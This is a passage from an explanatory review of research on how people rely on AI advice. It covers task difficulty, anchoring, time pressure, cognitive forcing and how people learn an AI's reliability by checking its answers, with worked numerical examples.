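Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful gain. The entire increase came from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants, the interval for that difference includes zero.

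The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, they were equally sure whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. The interval for the rise in confidence when accepting a wrong answer only just excludes zero and is based on 11 judgements in each condition.

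The search model predicts that people would have caught more errors if the interface had made them easier to find. One reason they didn't may be that its checklist repeated the agent's own claims. The interface made it easier to check what the agent had reported, but the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Unlike someone checking a maze, who can see the walls as well as the route, someone checking an agent's trace sees only the pages that the agent opened. One participant remarked that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

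## Task difficulty and reliance on algorithmic advice

People accepted more wrong answers on harder mazes and harder biographies. Other experiments vary difficulty without giving participants an explanation of the advice. Participants see an estimate, learn whether it comes from an algorithm or other people, and decide how far to follow it.

### Measuring the weight people place on advice

In most of these experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees the advice and may then revise. The weight on advice is the revision divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

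(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 400 people, learns that an algorithm counted 600, and changes the guess to 500. The guess moved by 100 out of a possible 200, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1.

The ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who first guesses 598, sees advice of 600 and settles on 590 scores −4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, therefore leaves out gaps below five units and cuts off the remaining ratios at 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains that how people use advice can also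 depend on how far it is from their first estimate. This complicates studies of difficulty, because first estimates tend to be further off on hard tasks.

Most reported weights on advice are below one half. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists values of 0.35 to 0.45 for perceptual and forecasting tasks, and 0.15 to 0.30 for national security professionals. A low weight doesn't prove that people distrust machines, because Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004) found that people also favour their own opinion over a human adviser's.

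The best weight depends on who is more accurate. If the person's typical error is H, the adviser's is A, their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

H² / (H² + A²).

The best weight to give the adviser's estimate is 0.5 when the person and the adviser are equally accurate, and 0.8 when the person's typical error is twice the adviser's. If a harder task doubles both errors, the best weight stays at 0.8. Extra weight on hard tasks is therefore justified only if difficulty increases the person's error by a larger factor than the adviser's.

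### Two reasons to rely more on harder tasks

A harder task lowers a person's own chance of being right and takes more effort. The accept-or-solve rule sets the accuracy the AI needs at the person's own accuracy minus effort divided by stakes, so both changes lower it. When the only way to check an answer is to redo the work, checking takes the same effort as solving.

The table applies the rule to four kinds of brief, with stakes of 600 minutes.

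| Brief | Chance that the analyst is right alone | Time to write it alone (minutes) | Lowest AI accuracy worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 90 | 83% |
| Easier to get wrong | 90% | 90 | 75% |
| Slower to write | 98% | 150 | 73% |
| Both | 90% | 150 | 65% |

If the AI gets 80% of briefs right, the analyst should write the ordinary brief alone and accept the AI's version of the other three. An observer who sees only that the analyst accepts the AI's version more often can't tell whether the analyst feared making a mistake or wanted to save an hour.

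Accepting the AI's answer can be the better choice even when the AI also does worse on the harder task. If its accuracy falls to 70% on the brief that is harder in both ways, the analyst should still accept its answer, but the colleague who uses these briefs then receives three times as many faulty ones as the analyst would have written.

Higher stakes would help separate the two reasons, because they shrink the allowance for effort but leave the difference in accuracy unchanged. If an error wasted 6,000 minutes, an AI that was right 90% of the time would be worth accepting on the brief the analyst often gets wrong, but not on the one that only takes longer to write. The 50-cent bonus in the maze experiments raised the stakes and reduced overreliance. This suggests that effort matters, but the experiment with the bonus used only hard mazes.

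Two other studies each isolate one of the reasons fairly well. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people with AI help finished difficult tasks about 26 seconds faster than people without it (standard error 12 seconds), but were no faster on easy ones. The effort saved therefore grew with difficulty, although participants expected a speedup on 18 of the 24 tasks. *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) instead varied people's skill by giving them low, medium or high levels of training on the same task. Everyone took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the difference in experience.

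In experiments that measure the weight on advice, following the advice also saves much less effort, because participants have to make their own estimate before they see it.

### Counting people in a crowd

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,500 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant estimated the number of people in five easy and five hard photographs, which showed between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. In the first experiment, people were less accurate, less confident and slower on the hard photographs.

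The researchers attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments the advice was always the true number, whatever its label. The table gives the estimated changes in the weight on advice.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 530 | 514 | 456 |
| Hard photograph instead of easy | +0.150 | +0.139 | +0.160 |
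| Algorithm label instead of crowd label | +0.114 | +0.069 | +0.135 |
| Further effect of the algorithm label on hard photographs | +0.036 | +0.038 | +0.037 |

Bogert and colleagues emphasise the last row, which shows that difficulty increased reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the crowd. The estimate hardly varies across the three experiments, though each experiment provides only moderately strong evidence for it (p-values between 0.028 and 0.037). It is also only about a quarter of the size of the general effect of difficulty, which was that harder photographs made people rely more on advice of either kind.

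Saving effort doesn't seem to explain this. In the first experiment, people spent relatively more time on their second answer when the photograph was hard. The later experiments found no clear difference in time once the analysis included the other variables.

The extra reliance was sensible in the first two experiments, because the advice was perfect and people's own guesses were worse on the hard photographs. Participants gave the advice an average weight of about 0.5 and should have followed it much more, but they had no way of knowing it was perfect.

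In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Bogert's (2021) dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, gives the full results, which can be used to work out how much more weight people gave to correct advice than to doubled advice.

| Label on the advice | Easy photographs | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | +0.114 | −0.032 |
| Algorithm | +0.149 | +0.003 |

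People gave correct advice more weight than doubled advice (twice the true count) on easy photographs, but gave the two about equal weight on hard ones. With the crowd label, difficulty raised the weight on correct advice by only 0.02 and the weight on doubled advice by 0.17, so most of the added reliance in this experiment was on wrong advice. This is probably because people can easily see that a photograph of 20 people doesn't show 40, but few can tell 2,000 from 4,000. Difficulty thus made people need advice more and made bad advice harder to recognise. Correct and doubled advice also raised people's confidence by more similar amounts on hard photographs.

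These averages leave out people who always copied the advice or always ignored it. Bogert and colleagues removed 14 such people from the first experiment, 67 from the second and 39 from the third. Several people in the second experiment mistakenly thought the instructions told them to copy the advice, but the exclusions also removed anyone who copied it by choice, and those people would have relied on the advice most.

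Bogert and colleagues cite *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, as evidence that people rely more on advice when tasks are harder. Gino and Moore reported that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. That result is now weak evidence. In a 2024 statement on the Many Co-Authors page about the source of the paper's data, Moore wrote that he never had the raw data, that a replication fails to confirm the results and that he is unsure what to think of the claims.

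### Tasks that are hard for people but not for the AI

Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks even though the AI was less accurate on them. Whether the added reliance is justified depends on how the AI's error rate changes as tasks get harder for people, and few experiments vary the two separately. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that research had estimated difficulty for people and for AI independently and had not adequately examined the differences between them.

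In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly and got about one in five wrong at every level of difficulty.

They then paid other people to predict whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would get a question right. For every ten percentage points of added difficulty, the predicted success rate fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed, so its advantage over people grew by nine or ten points, rather than the roughly three that participants expected. On these questions, relying more on the AI for harder problems was justified, and to a greater degree than participants'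 beliefs implied. However, participants were predicting other people's success, and they may judge their own ability differently.

In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should answer a question. The AI was right 66% of the time on both sets of questions, while humans were right 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. Participants did not answer the questions themselves, so the effort of answering could not affect their choices. They made 60 choices, learning after each one whether their pick had answered correctly, and then chose who should answer ten questions of each kind.

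The best policy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants chose that policy and 34% gave the AI all the questions. When the researchers presented it as a neutral black box, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave the AI all the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people treat an AI like a person with a single level of ability, so they assume that an AI that does well on hard questions must also do well on easy ones. Compared with the best policy, giving the AI all the questions yields only about 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20, while giving them all to humans yields 4.3 fewer.

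An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Participants tended to overestimate the AI relative to themselves.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react when a generative AI fails at simple things. In the study, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

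Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's success rate had carried over to the new tasks, going from five errors to one would have made it worth 20 cents more, but bids rose by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have kept bids low. Bids were similar whether the errors were on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and chance could easily produce that gap. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy question. But participants in the diagram experiment saw all ten results, which may have made the pattern of errors easy to learn.

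*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI advice on questions that were hard for the AI itself. People received 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model's answer was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Accuracy rose by about ten points across all the questions, so the advice was useful even though most of it was wrong. But people adopted incorrect suggestions more often than not, although the system depended on their judgement for these questions.

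*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users while varying both task difficulty and AI quality. Overreliance rises from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks get harder, and on hard tasks it is 0.38 with a poor AI and 0.16 with a good one. The simulated users follow rules that the researchers chose, so the figures are consequences of those rules, not measurements of human behaviour.

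### When people resist advice

Other experiments have found that people give algorithms too little weight, a pattern called algorithm aversion. Qi and Wang describe a 2015 study in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing its forecasts, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. Bogert notes that people in the same study preferred the algorithm before they saw it make a mistake. Bogert's own participants gave less weight overall to advice that had been doubled, and the weight fell by about 0.035 more for the algorithm than for the crowd.

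The kind of mistake an AI makes can also affect reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a real parenting chatbot. Of those who saw more reasonable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw answers that were equally useless but further from anything a person would have said. The chatbot's overall quality was high, but parents judged it by errors that were a poor guide to that quality.

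People are also averse to algorithmic advice when a task seems to call for human judgement. Qi and Wang cite experiments by Castelo and colleagues, with more than 1,400 people online and 56,000 in the field, in which consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they saw as subjective. The crowd-photograph task had a correct answer, and Bogert and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to tasks without one.

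Even on tasks with a correct answer, difficulty doesn't always increase reliance. In the experiments in *They don't Know Better than I do*, people made difficult visual judgements, with average accuracy below 70% in the first experiment, and were offered a group's opinion. The paper concludes that people prefer seeing for themselves. A group's opinion may be less persuasive than a precise number from an algorithm, and people may feel they should trust their own eyes.

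The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* says in its discussion that forecasters used their own information most of the time and took the machine's advice when the task was difficult. Only the best forecasters could recognise when the machine was more helpful. Bogert and colleagues, however, cite the paper as finding that people rely less on algorithms when tasks get harder.

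Telling people how accurate each adviser is may remove some of these differences. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, human advice influenced people more than AI advice when both were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy varied and participants could see by how much. Participants in *Adapting to the algorithm* knew the algorithm's accuracy and received feedback on their own accuracy. Most asked for its help on harder items and ignored or overruled it on easier ones.

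## Time pressure and anchoring on the AI's answer

In the search model, the analyst checks each brief for as long as another minute is worth spending. In practice, several briefs are often waiting and there isn't time to check them all properly. An extra minute on one brief then has to achieve more to be worth spending, because it leaves less time for the others.

### Sharing limited time between answers

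If a minute of checking costs p minutes instead of one, the analyst should keep checking a brief as long as

q e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > p,

and the break-even error rate rises to q* = pκ/(c − R).

With no time limit, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes for a brief with a 10% error rate and 4.3 minutes for one with a 2% error rate. If only ten minutes are available for both, p has to rise to about 1.9 for the best checking times to add up to ten. This raises the break-even rate from 0.85% to 1.6%.

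| Time available (minutes) | Spent on the 10% brief | Spent on the 2% brief | Saved by one more minute | Escaped errors per 1,000 pairs | Total cost per pair (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 17 | 27.8 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 33 | 30.6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 50 | 36.8 |

With six minutes, the analyst should check only the riskier brief. Even after those six minutes, it has a 3% chance of containing an unfound error, compared with 2% for the unchecked safer brief. When both briefs are worth checking, the riskier one should get κ ln(10%/2%), or eight minutes, more than the other. With ten minutes in total, this split lets through 33 errors per thousand pairs of briefs, compared with 44 for an even split.

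Without a time limit, a calibrated analyst lets through the same share of errors however good the AI is, as long as checking is still worthwhile. With six minutes for both briefs, halving both error rates halves the number of errors that get through, from 50 to 25 per thousand pairs, because the analyst has no spare checking time to cut.

Over-trust also does less harm, provided it applies equally to both briefs. An analyst who thinks the AI makes a third as many errors as it does will still spend all six minutes on the riskier brief. Mistaking which brief is riskier does far more harm, since spending the six minutes on the 2% brief lets through 106 errors per thousand pairs.

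### Why people end up near the first answer they see

Anchoring is the tendency to end up close to the first answer one sees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1974, argued that people start from that answer and adjust too little.

One account, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), treats anchoring as a bias in how people weigh evidence. It models the bias as a distorted form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. For a yes-or-no question, an unbiased person multiplies the odds implied by their own evidence by the odds implied by the AI's answer. The model raises the AI's odds to a power β, which is 1 for an unbiased person and greater than 1 for an anchored one.

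Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, so its answer carries odds of 4 to 1. The person's own reading of the case favours the opposite answer by 6 to 1. With β at 1, the combined odds are 6 to 4 against the AI, so the person should overrule it. With β at 2, the person treats the AI's answer as carrying odds of 16 to 1 and accepts it.

The other account comes from a 2018 model by Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, which Rastogi and colleagues draw on. In this model, people stop adjusting because the accuracy they would gain isn't worth the extra time, so stopping short is reasonable. Psychologists call this behaviour resource-rational.

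A simple example shows how this produces an anchor. The AI estimates a company's growth at 20%, and the analyst would settle on 12% with unlimited time. Each minute of thought closes half of the remaining gap between the analyst's estimate and 12%, and each percentage point of error wastes three minutes later. The first minute of thought saves twelve minutes, the second six, the third three and the fourth one and a half. A fifth would save less than a minute, so the analyst stops after four, at 12.5%. If the analyst has only two minutes, the estimate ends at 14%. If each point of error wastes 30 minutes instead of three, the analyst thinks for seven minutes and ends at 12.1%. In every case the estimate ends up too close to the AI's figure, even though the analyst has acted reasonably.

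The two accounts differ most clearly on the effect of stakes. Stakes should change how long a resource-rational person thinks, but they should not change a fixed β. The larger bonus had an effect in the maze experiments, which favours the resource-rational account.

Giving people extra time is a weaker test because either account can explain an improvement. The resource-rational account predicts that extra time helps people who would otherwise run out of time. But someone with β fixed at 2 may also use the time to find evidence strong enough to outweigh their exaggerated trust in the AI.

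### Giving people more time

Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time on 47 Mechanical Turk workers, who predicted whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice questions with feedback, participants answered 36 more with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question, in four randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on early. On eight questions the AI had got right, the researchers reversed the displayed prediction, so that a trained participant had reason to reject it.

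People rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by about one percentage point (interval 0.1 to 1.8). On the other 28 questions, people rejected only about 10% of the predictions at every time limit, even though about a quarter were wrong, so more time helped only where people knew enough to spot the mistake.

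The researchers then asked how to divide a fixed amount of time. They assumed that more time raises accuracy when the AI's confidence is low and reduces it when the AI's confidence is high, because people end up rejecting good advice. Under that assumption, the best plan is to give the minimum time to high-confidence answers and the rest to low-confidence ones. In the search model, checking a safe answer does no harm, but it takes time away from checking a risky one, so the best plan is similar.

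They tested the plan on 479 people, who saw three facts about each student that the AI did not have. The AI's confidence was high on 20 of the 40 questions and low on the other 20.

| Group | Seconds per question | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was doubtful and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for all | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
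| More time when the AI was doubtful | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. Extra time on low-confidence answers helped only when people also saw that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label alone may explain the benefit. The AI was wrong on about 30% of its high-confidence predictions and 50% of its low-confidence ones. In the search model, that difference justifies spending only about 0.5κ longer on a low-confidence answer than on a high-confidence one.

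People were given 25 seconds to answer questions on which the AI had low confidence and was wrong. They got 61.8% right when they worked alone and 37.5% right when they saw the AI's prediction without its confidence. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right on only 60% of the test questions. People who believed the figure had good reason to follow the AI over their own judgement. The gap therefore combines anchoring with over-trust that the experiment created. The rate of agreement can't separate the two, so the gap doesn't show that anchoring persists however much time people have.

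### Working against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) studied people who solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Each alien had one best medicine and sometimes a second-best one, which scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Overreliance here means following a second-best or wrong recommendation.

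In the second of their two experiments, 316 people each worked for one 20-minute session. Half saw a countdown for the session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, some only after giving their own answer, and some not at all. A further group got a random mix. The last column is the average score multiplied by the number of puzzles that fit into 20 minutes at the average speed.

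| AI's recommendation | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Overreliance | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% | 12 |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% | 22 |
| After own answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% | 12 |
| After own answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% | 17 |
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | – | 9 |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – | 14 |

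The timer raised overreliance by 18 points among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, but their average score fell by only 0.03. Under the timer, seeing the recommendation at once earned people about five more points per session than answering first and lost them about two and a half more to mistakes, which is a net gain. Answering first is better only if losing a point does more than about twice as much harm as earning one does good.

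However, participants were not simply maximising points. Accepting every recommendation within ten seconds would have earned about 84 points at an average score of 0.70. The instructions stressed treating patients correctly, and participants seem to have taken that seriously.

In the earlier experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed. After a timed shift, they kept up the faster pace even without the timer. If the timer had only made each minute more valuable, they should have slowed down again. They may have learned to solve the puzzles faster, or formed a habit of hurrying. The timer did not clearly raise overreliance among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle (p = 0.13), perhaps because they were still hurrying in the untimed shifts.

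People sometimes rely more on an AI when they have more time. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer a counting or spatial puzzle, see the AI's suggestion and then make a final decision. They limited the time for the first answer and the final decision separately. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision, but the effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

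The apparent conflict with Rastogi and colleagues, who found that more time made people reject the AI more often, may come from which answer people anchored on. Participants in the puzzle study already had their own answer, and Cao and colleagues report that they generally stuck to it, so moving towards the AI's answer would have taken time. On this reading, a time limit keeps people close to whichever answer they had first, but neither experiment tested this directly.

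Professionals show a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert whose own estimate had been right switched to an inaccurate AI estimate. The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

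An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports that experts moved towards the AI's answer by an average of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their confidence barely changed. A shift of this size can be sensible. If 0.49 was the right weight to give the AI's answer without a limit, then by the formula for the best weight on advice, 0.55 is right once hurrying makes the experts' own typical error about 13% larger. Hurrying did make their unaided estimates worse, and the AI softened that effect. Part of the shift may also be noise, since experts who give a hurried second estimate after two weeks will sometimes change their answer for reasons unrelated to the AI.

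Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless uses time pressure to test a new measure of reliance. It gave 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 four hours, on the reasoning that a valid measure should be higher for the first group. That expectation is reasonable for long tasks where AI does much of the work, but the mixed results make it a weak basis for judging a measure.

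### Making people think first

A timer makes it harder to think carefully, whereas cognitive forcing makes it easier or makes quick acceptance of the AI's answer less attractive. Buçinca, Malaya and their co-author tested three cognitive forcing designs. In one, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to answer before seeing it. In the third, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

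Once people have answered for themselves, accepting the AI's answer no longer saves them any effort, so under the accept-or-solve rule they should accept only an AI at least as accurate as they are. For the analyst who gets 98% of briefs right alone, this raises the accuracy the AI needs from 83% to 98%. But the analyst has then spent 90 minutes on every brief, which is the time the AI was supposed to save. By contrast, thinking during the 30-second wait takes no extra time.

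Participants in the experiment looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. The table shows how often people identified it. The figures for correct AI answers follow from the other two rows.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
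| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who accepted its answer from 64% to 48% and raised accuracy by 19 points, though people with no AI still did much better. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have reduced accuracy by about five points. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and loss nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

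If the gain and loss stayed the same for other AIs, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four points, before counting the extra effort. The same arithmetic supports using forcing only on the answers most likely to be wrong.

The best design may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis of hard alien puzzles under a timer, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who tended to overrely scored 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the AI's recommendation immediately. Other people did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation immediately. Kokje et al. (2026) also compared immediate and delayed advice in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* and concluded that no single design suits every use.

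## Learning how reliable an AI is by checking it

The models so far treat the analyst's belief about the AI's error rate as given. The most direct way to form that belief is to check the AI's work. Each check shows whether one brief is right and adds the result to the AI's record, which should affect how the analyst treats every later brief of the same kind.

### Counting right and wrong answers

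Suppose again that a ten-minute check finds every error and never rejects a correct brief. The analyst knows nothing about a new AI tool and considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n checks, w of which found an error, Bayes' rule gives an expected error rate of

(w + 1) / (n + 2).

The analyst's estimate of the AI's error rate is one half before the first check and about 8% after ten checks that find no errors. After 57 such checks it is 1/59, the rate at which checking a brief breaks even. Until then, each check is worth making for the current brief alone, so the analyst learns about the AI at no extra cost.

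Expecting an error rate of 1/59 is much weaker than being sure that the rate is no higher. An AI that gets 2% of briefs wrong would still pass 57 checks in a row about 32% of the time. To claim a rate below q with 95% confidence, the analyst needs enough clean checks, n, that an AI with error rate q would pass them all less than 5% of the time, or (1 − q)^n < 0.05. For 1/59 this takes 176 clean checks, or 29 hours of work. The number needed is roughly 3/q, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lijo applies the rule to the lower break-even rate of the search model, 0.85%, and gets 352 clean drafts.

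A single error sets the analyst back a long way.

| Errors found | Checks needed to expect a rate of 1/59 | Checks needed to claim a rate below 1/59 with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 176 |
| 1 | 116 | 279 |
| 2 | 175 | 370 |

The middle column is the relevant one for deciding whether to check the next brief. The expected loss from accepting a brief is proportional to the error rate, so the decision depends only on the average of the analyst's belief about that rate, however uncertain the belief is. The last column suits a firm that has to vouch for the AI to someone else. Its standard is hard to meet, since even an AI with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 41% chance of passing 176 checks without an error.

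These counts depend on the starting belief and on the quality of the check. The uniform prior is pessimistic, because it implies an expected error rate of 50%. An analyst who starts as if they had already seen 18 clean checks expects a 5% error rate, and needs only 39 more clean checks to lower it to 1/59. If the check catches only 70% of errors, a pass is weaker evidence, and the 95% claim takes 251 passes instead of 176.

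### Checking one brief to learn about the next

Suppose the analyst has heard enough about the tool to think it is one of two kinds. With 90% probability it is good and gets 0.5% of briefs wrong. Otherwise it is bad and gets 10% wrong. The expected error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.45%, which is below break-even. Accepting a brief loses 8.7 minutes on average and checking it loses 10.1, so checking the current brief loses about 1.4 minutes more than accepting it.

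The check finds an error 1.45% of the time. When it does, the chance that the AI is bad rises from 10% to 69%, and the expected error rate rises to 7.1%. Checking then saves about 31.6 minutes on each later brief. Multiplied by the 1.45% chance of finding an error, that is an expected saving of 0.46 minutes per later brief. If three similar briefs follow, the total expected saving is slightly less than the time the first check loses. If four follow, it is 1.8 minutes, which is enough to justify the first check.

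When many briefs are still to come, the analyst should check more than one. The table compares plans for 100 briefs. In each plan, the analyst checks the first few and accepts the rest if those contain no errors. If the analyst finds an error, they check every remaining brief.

| Briefs checked at the start | Average total cost (minutes) | Chance that a bad AI passes the trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 100% |
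| 1 | 826 | 90% |
| 5 | 702 | 59% |
| 17 | 599 | 17% |
| 40 | 707 | 1.5% |
| All 100 | 1,015 | – |

Checking the first 17 briefs is the best of these plans, although until one of those checks finds an error, none is worth doing for its own brief alone. Knowing from the start which kind of AI it was would reduce the total to 380 minutes, so the trial saves a little over half the time that this knowledge would save.

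### How a mistaken belief can last

An analyst who thinks only about the current brief would never make the first check, because 1.45% is below break-even. But the AI is bad in one case out of ten, and skipping the check then loses a net 49 minutes per brief. The analyst finds out only if the colleague who uses the briefs traces an error back to them. Someone who stops checking also stops learning how reliable the AI is, so the mistaken belief can last forever.

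Excessive suspicion usually corrects itself. An analyst who thinks the AI is worse than it is will check more than necessary, keep finding correct answers and gradually check less. But an analyst so suspicious that they write every brief without looking at the AI's draft can't correct that belief.

One remedy is to keep checking a few briefs at random after the trial. Checking one in twenty adds about 0.35 minutes per brief if the AI is good. If it is bad, the analyst will find an error after 200 briefs on average, which is slow but much better than never finding one.

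The random choice matters because checking only the briefs that the AI rates as low-confidence provides no evidence about the others, so the analyst wouldn't notice if errors became more common in those.

### Learning only from the cases one acts on

de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study a version of this trap in which the act of deciding determines what the person learns. A doctor sees a series of patients and has to decide whether to perform a biopsy on each one. The doctor forms an opinion, and a machine makes a recommendation. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who starts out unsure which.

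The doctor updates this belief with Bayes' rule, but only after a biopsy, because only a biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls this verification bias. A doctor who is fairly sure that the machine is better follows its recommendation on whether to perform a biopsy, and one who is fairly sure that it is worse follows their own opinion. A doctor who is less sure performs a biopsy either only when both they and the machine favor it or whenever at least one does, depending on the stakes and on how accurate each is.

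An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 70% and 30%. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that a doctor has the better machine by 9/7, and each false alarm divides them by 3. If 20 patients in 100 are ill, the better machine raises 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones. A doctor who follows the machine learns only from these 26 cases, which together make the odds that it is the better one about 70 times lower. The doctor never counts the 72 healthy patients the machine correctly left unflagged, and counting them would more than reverse that conclusion.

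As the doctor loses confidence in the machine, they go back to relying on their own opinion. The machine then no longer influences which patients get a biopsy, so the comparison is fair again and the machine does well. The doctor regains confidence and follows the machine again, and de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends.

A machine that is worse than the doctor can cause the opposite mistake when the illness is common. If 80 patients in 100 are ill, 56 of the machine's 62 alarms are correct, and the doctor never learns of the 24 ill patients it missed. The doctor may then permanently believe that the machine is better, though an early run of false alarms can first send them back to their own judgement. The invented numbers give the following results.

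| Share of patients who are ill | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | The doctor wavers for ever | The doctor learns the truth |
| 33% to 65% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor learns the truth |
| Above 65% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor may believe for ever that it is better |

Doctors who regularly overrule a good machine may therefore have no prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers are professors, emphasised this point when it announced the work. If the model includes mistrust, by giving the doctor's own opinion extra weight, the doctor switches at a different level of confidence, but the same kinds of failure are still possible.

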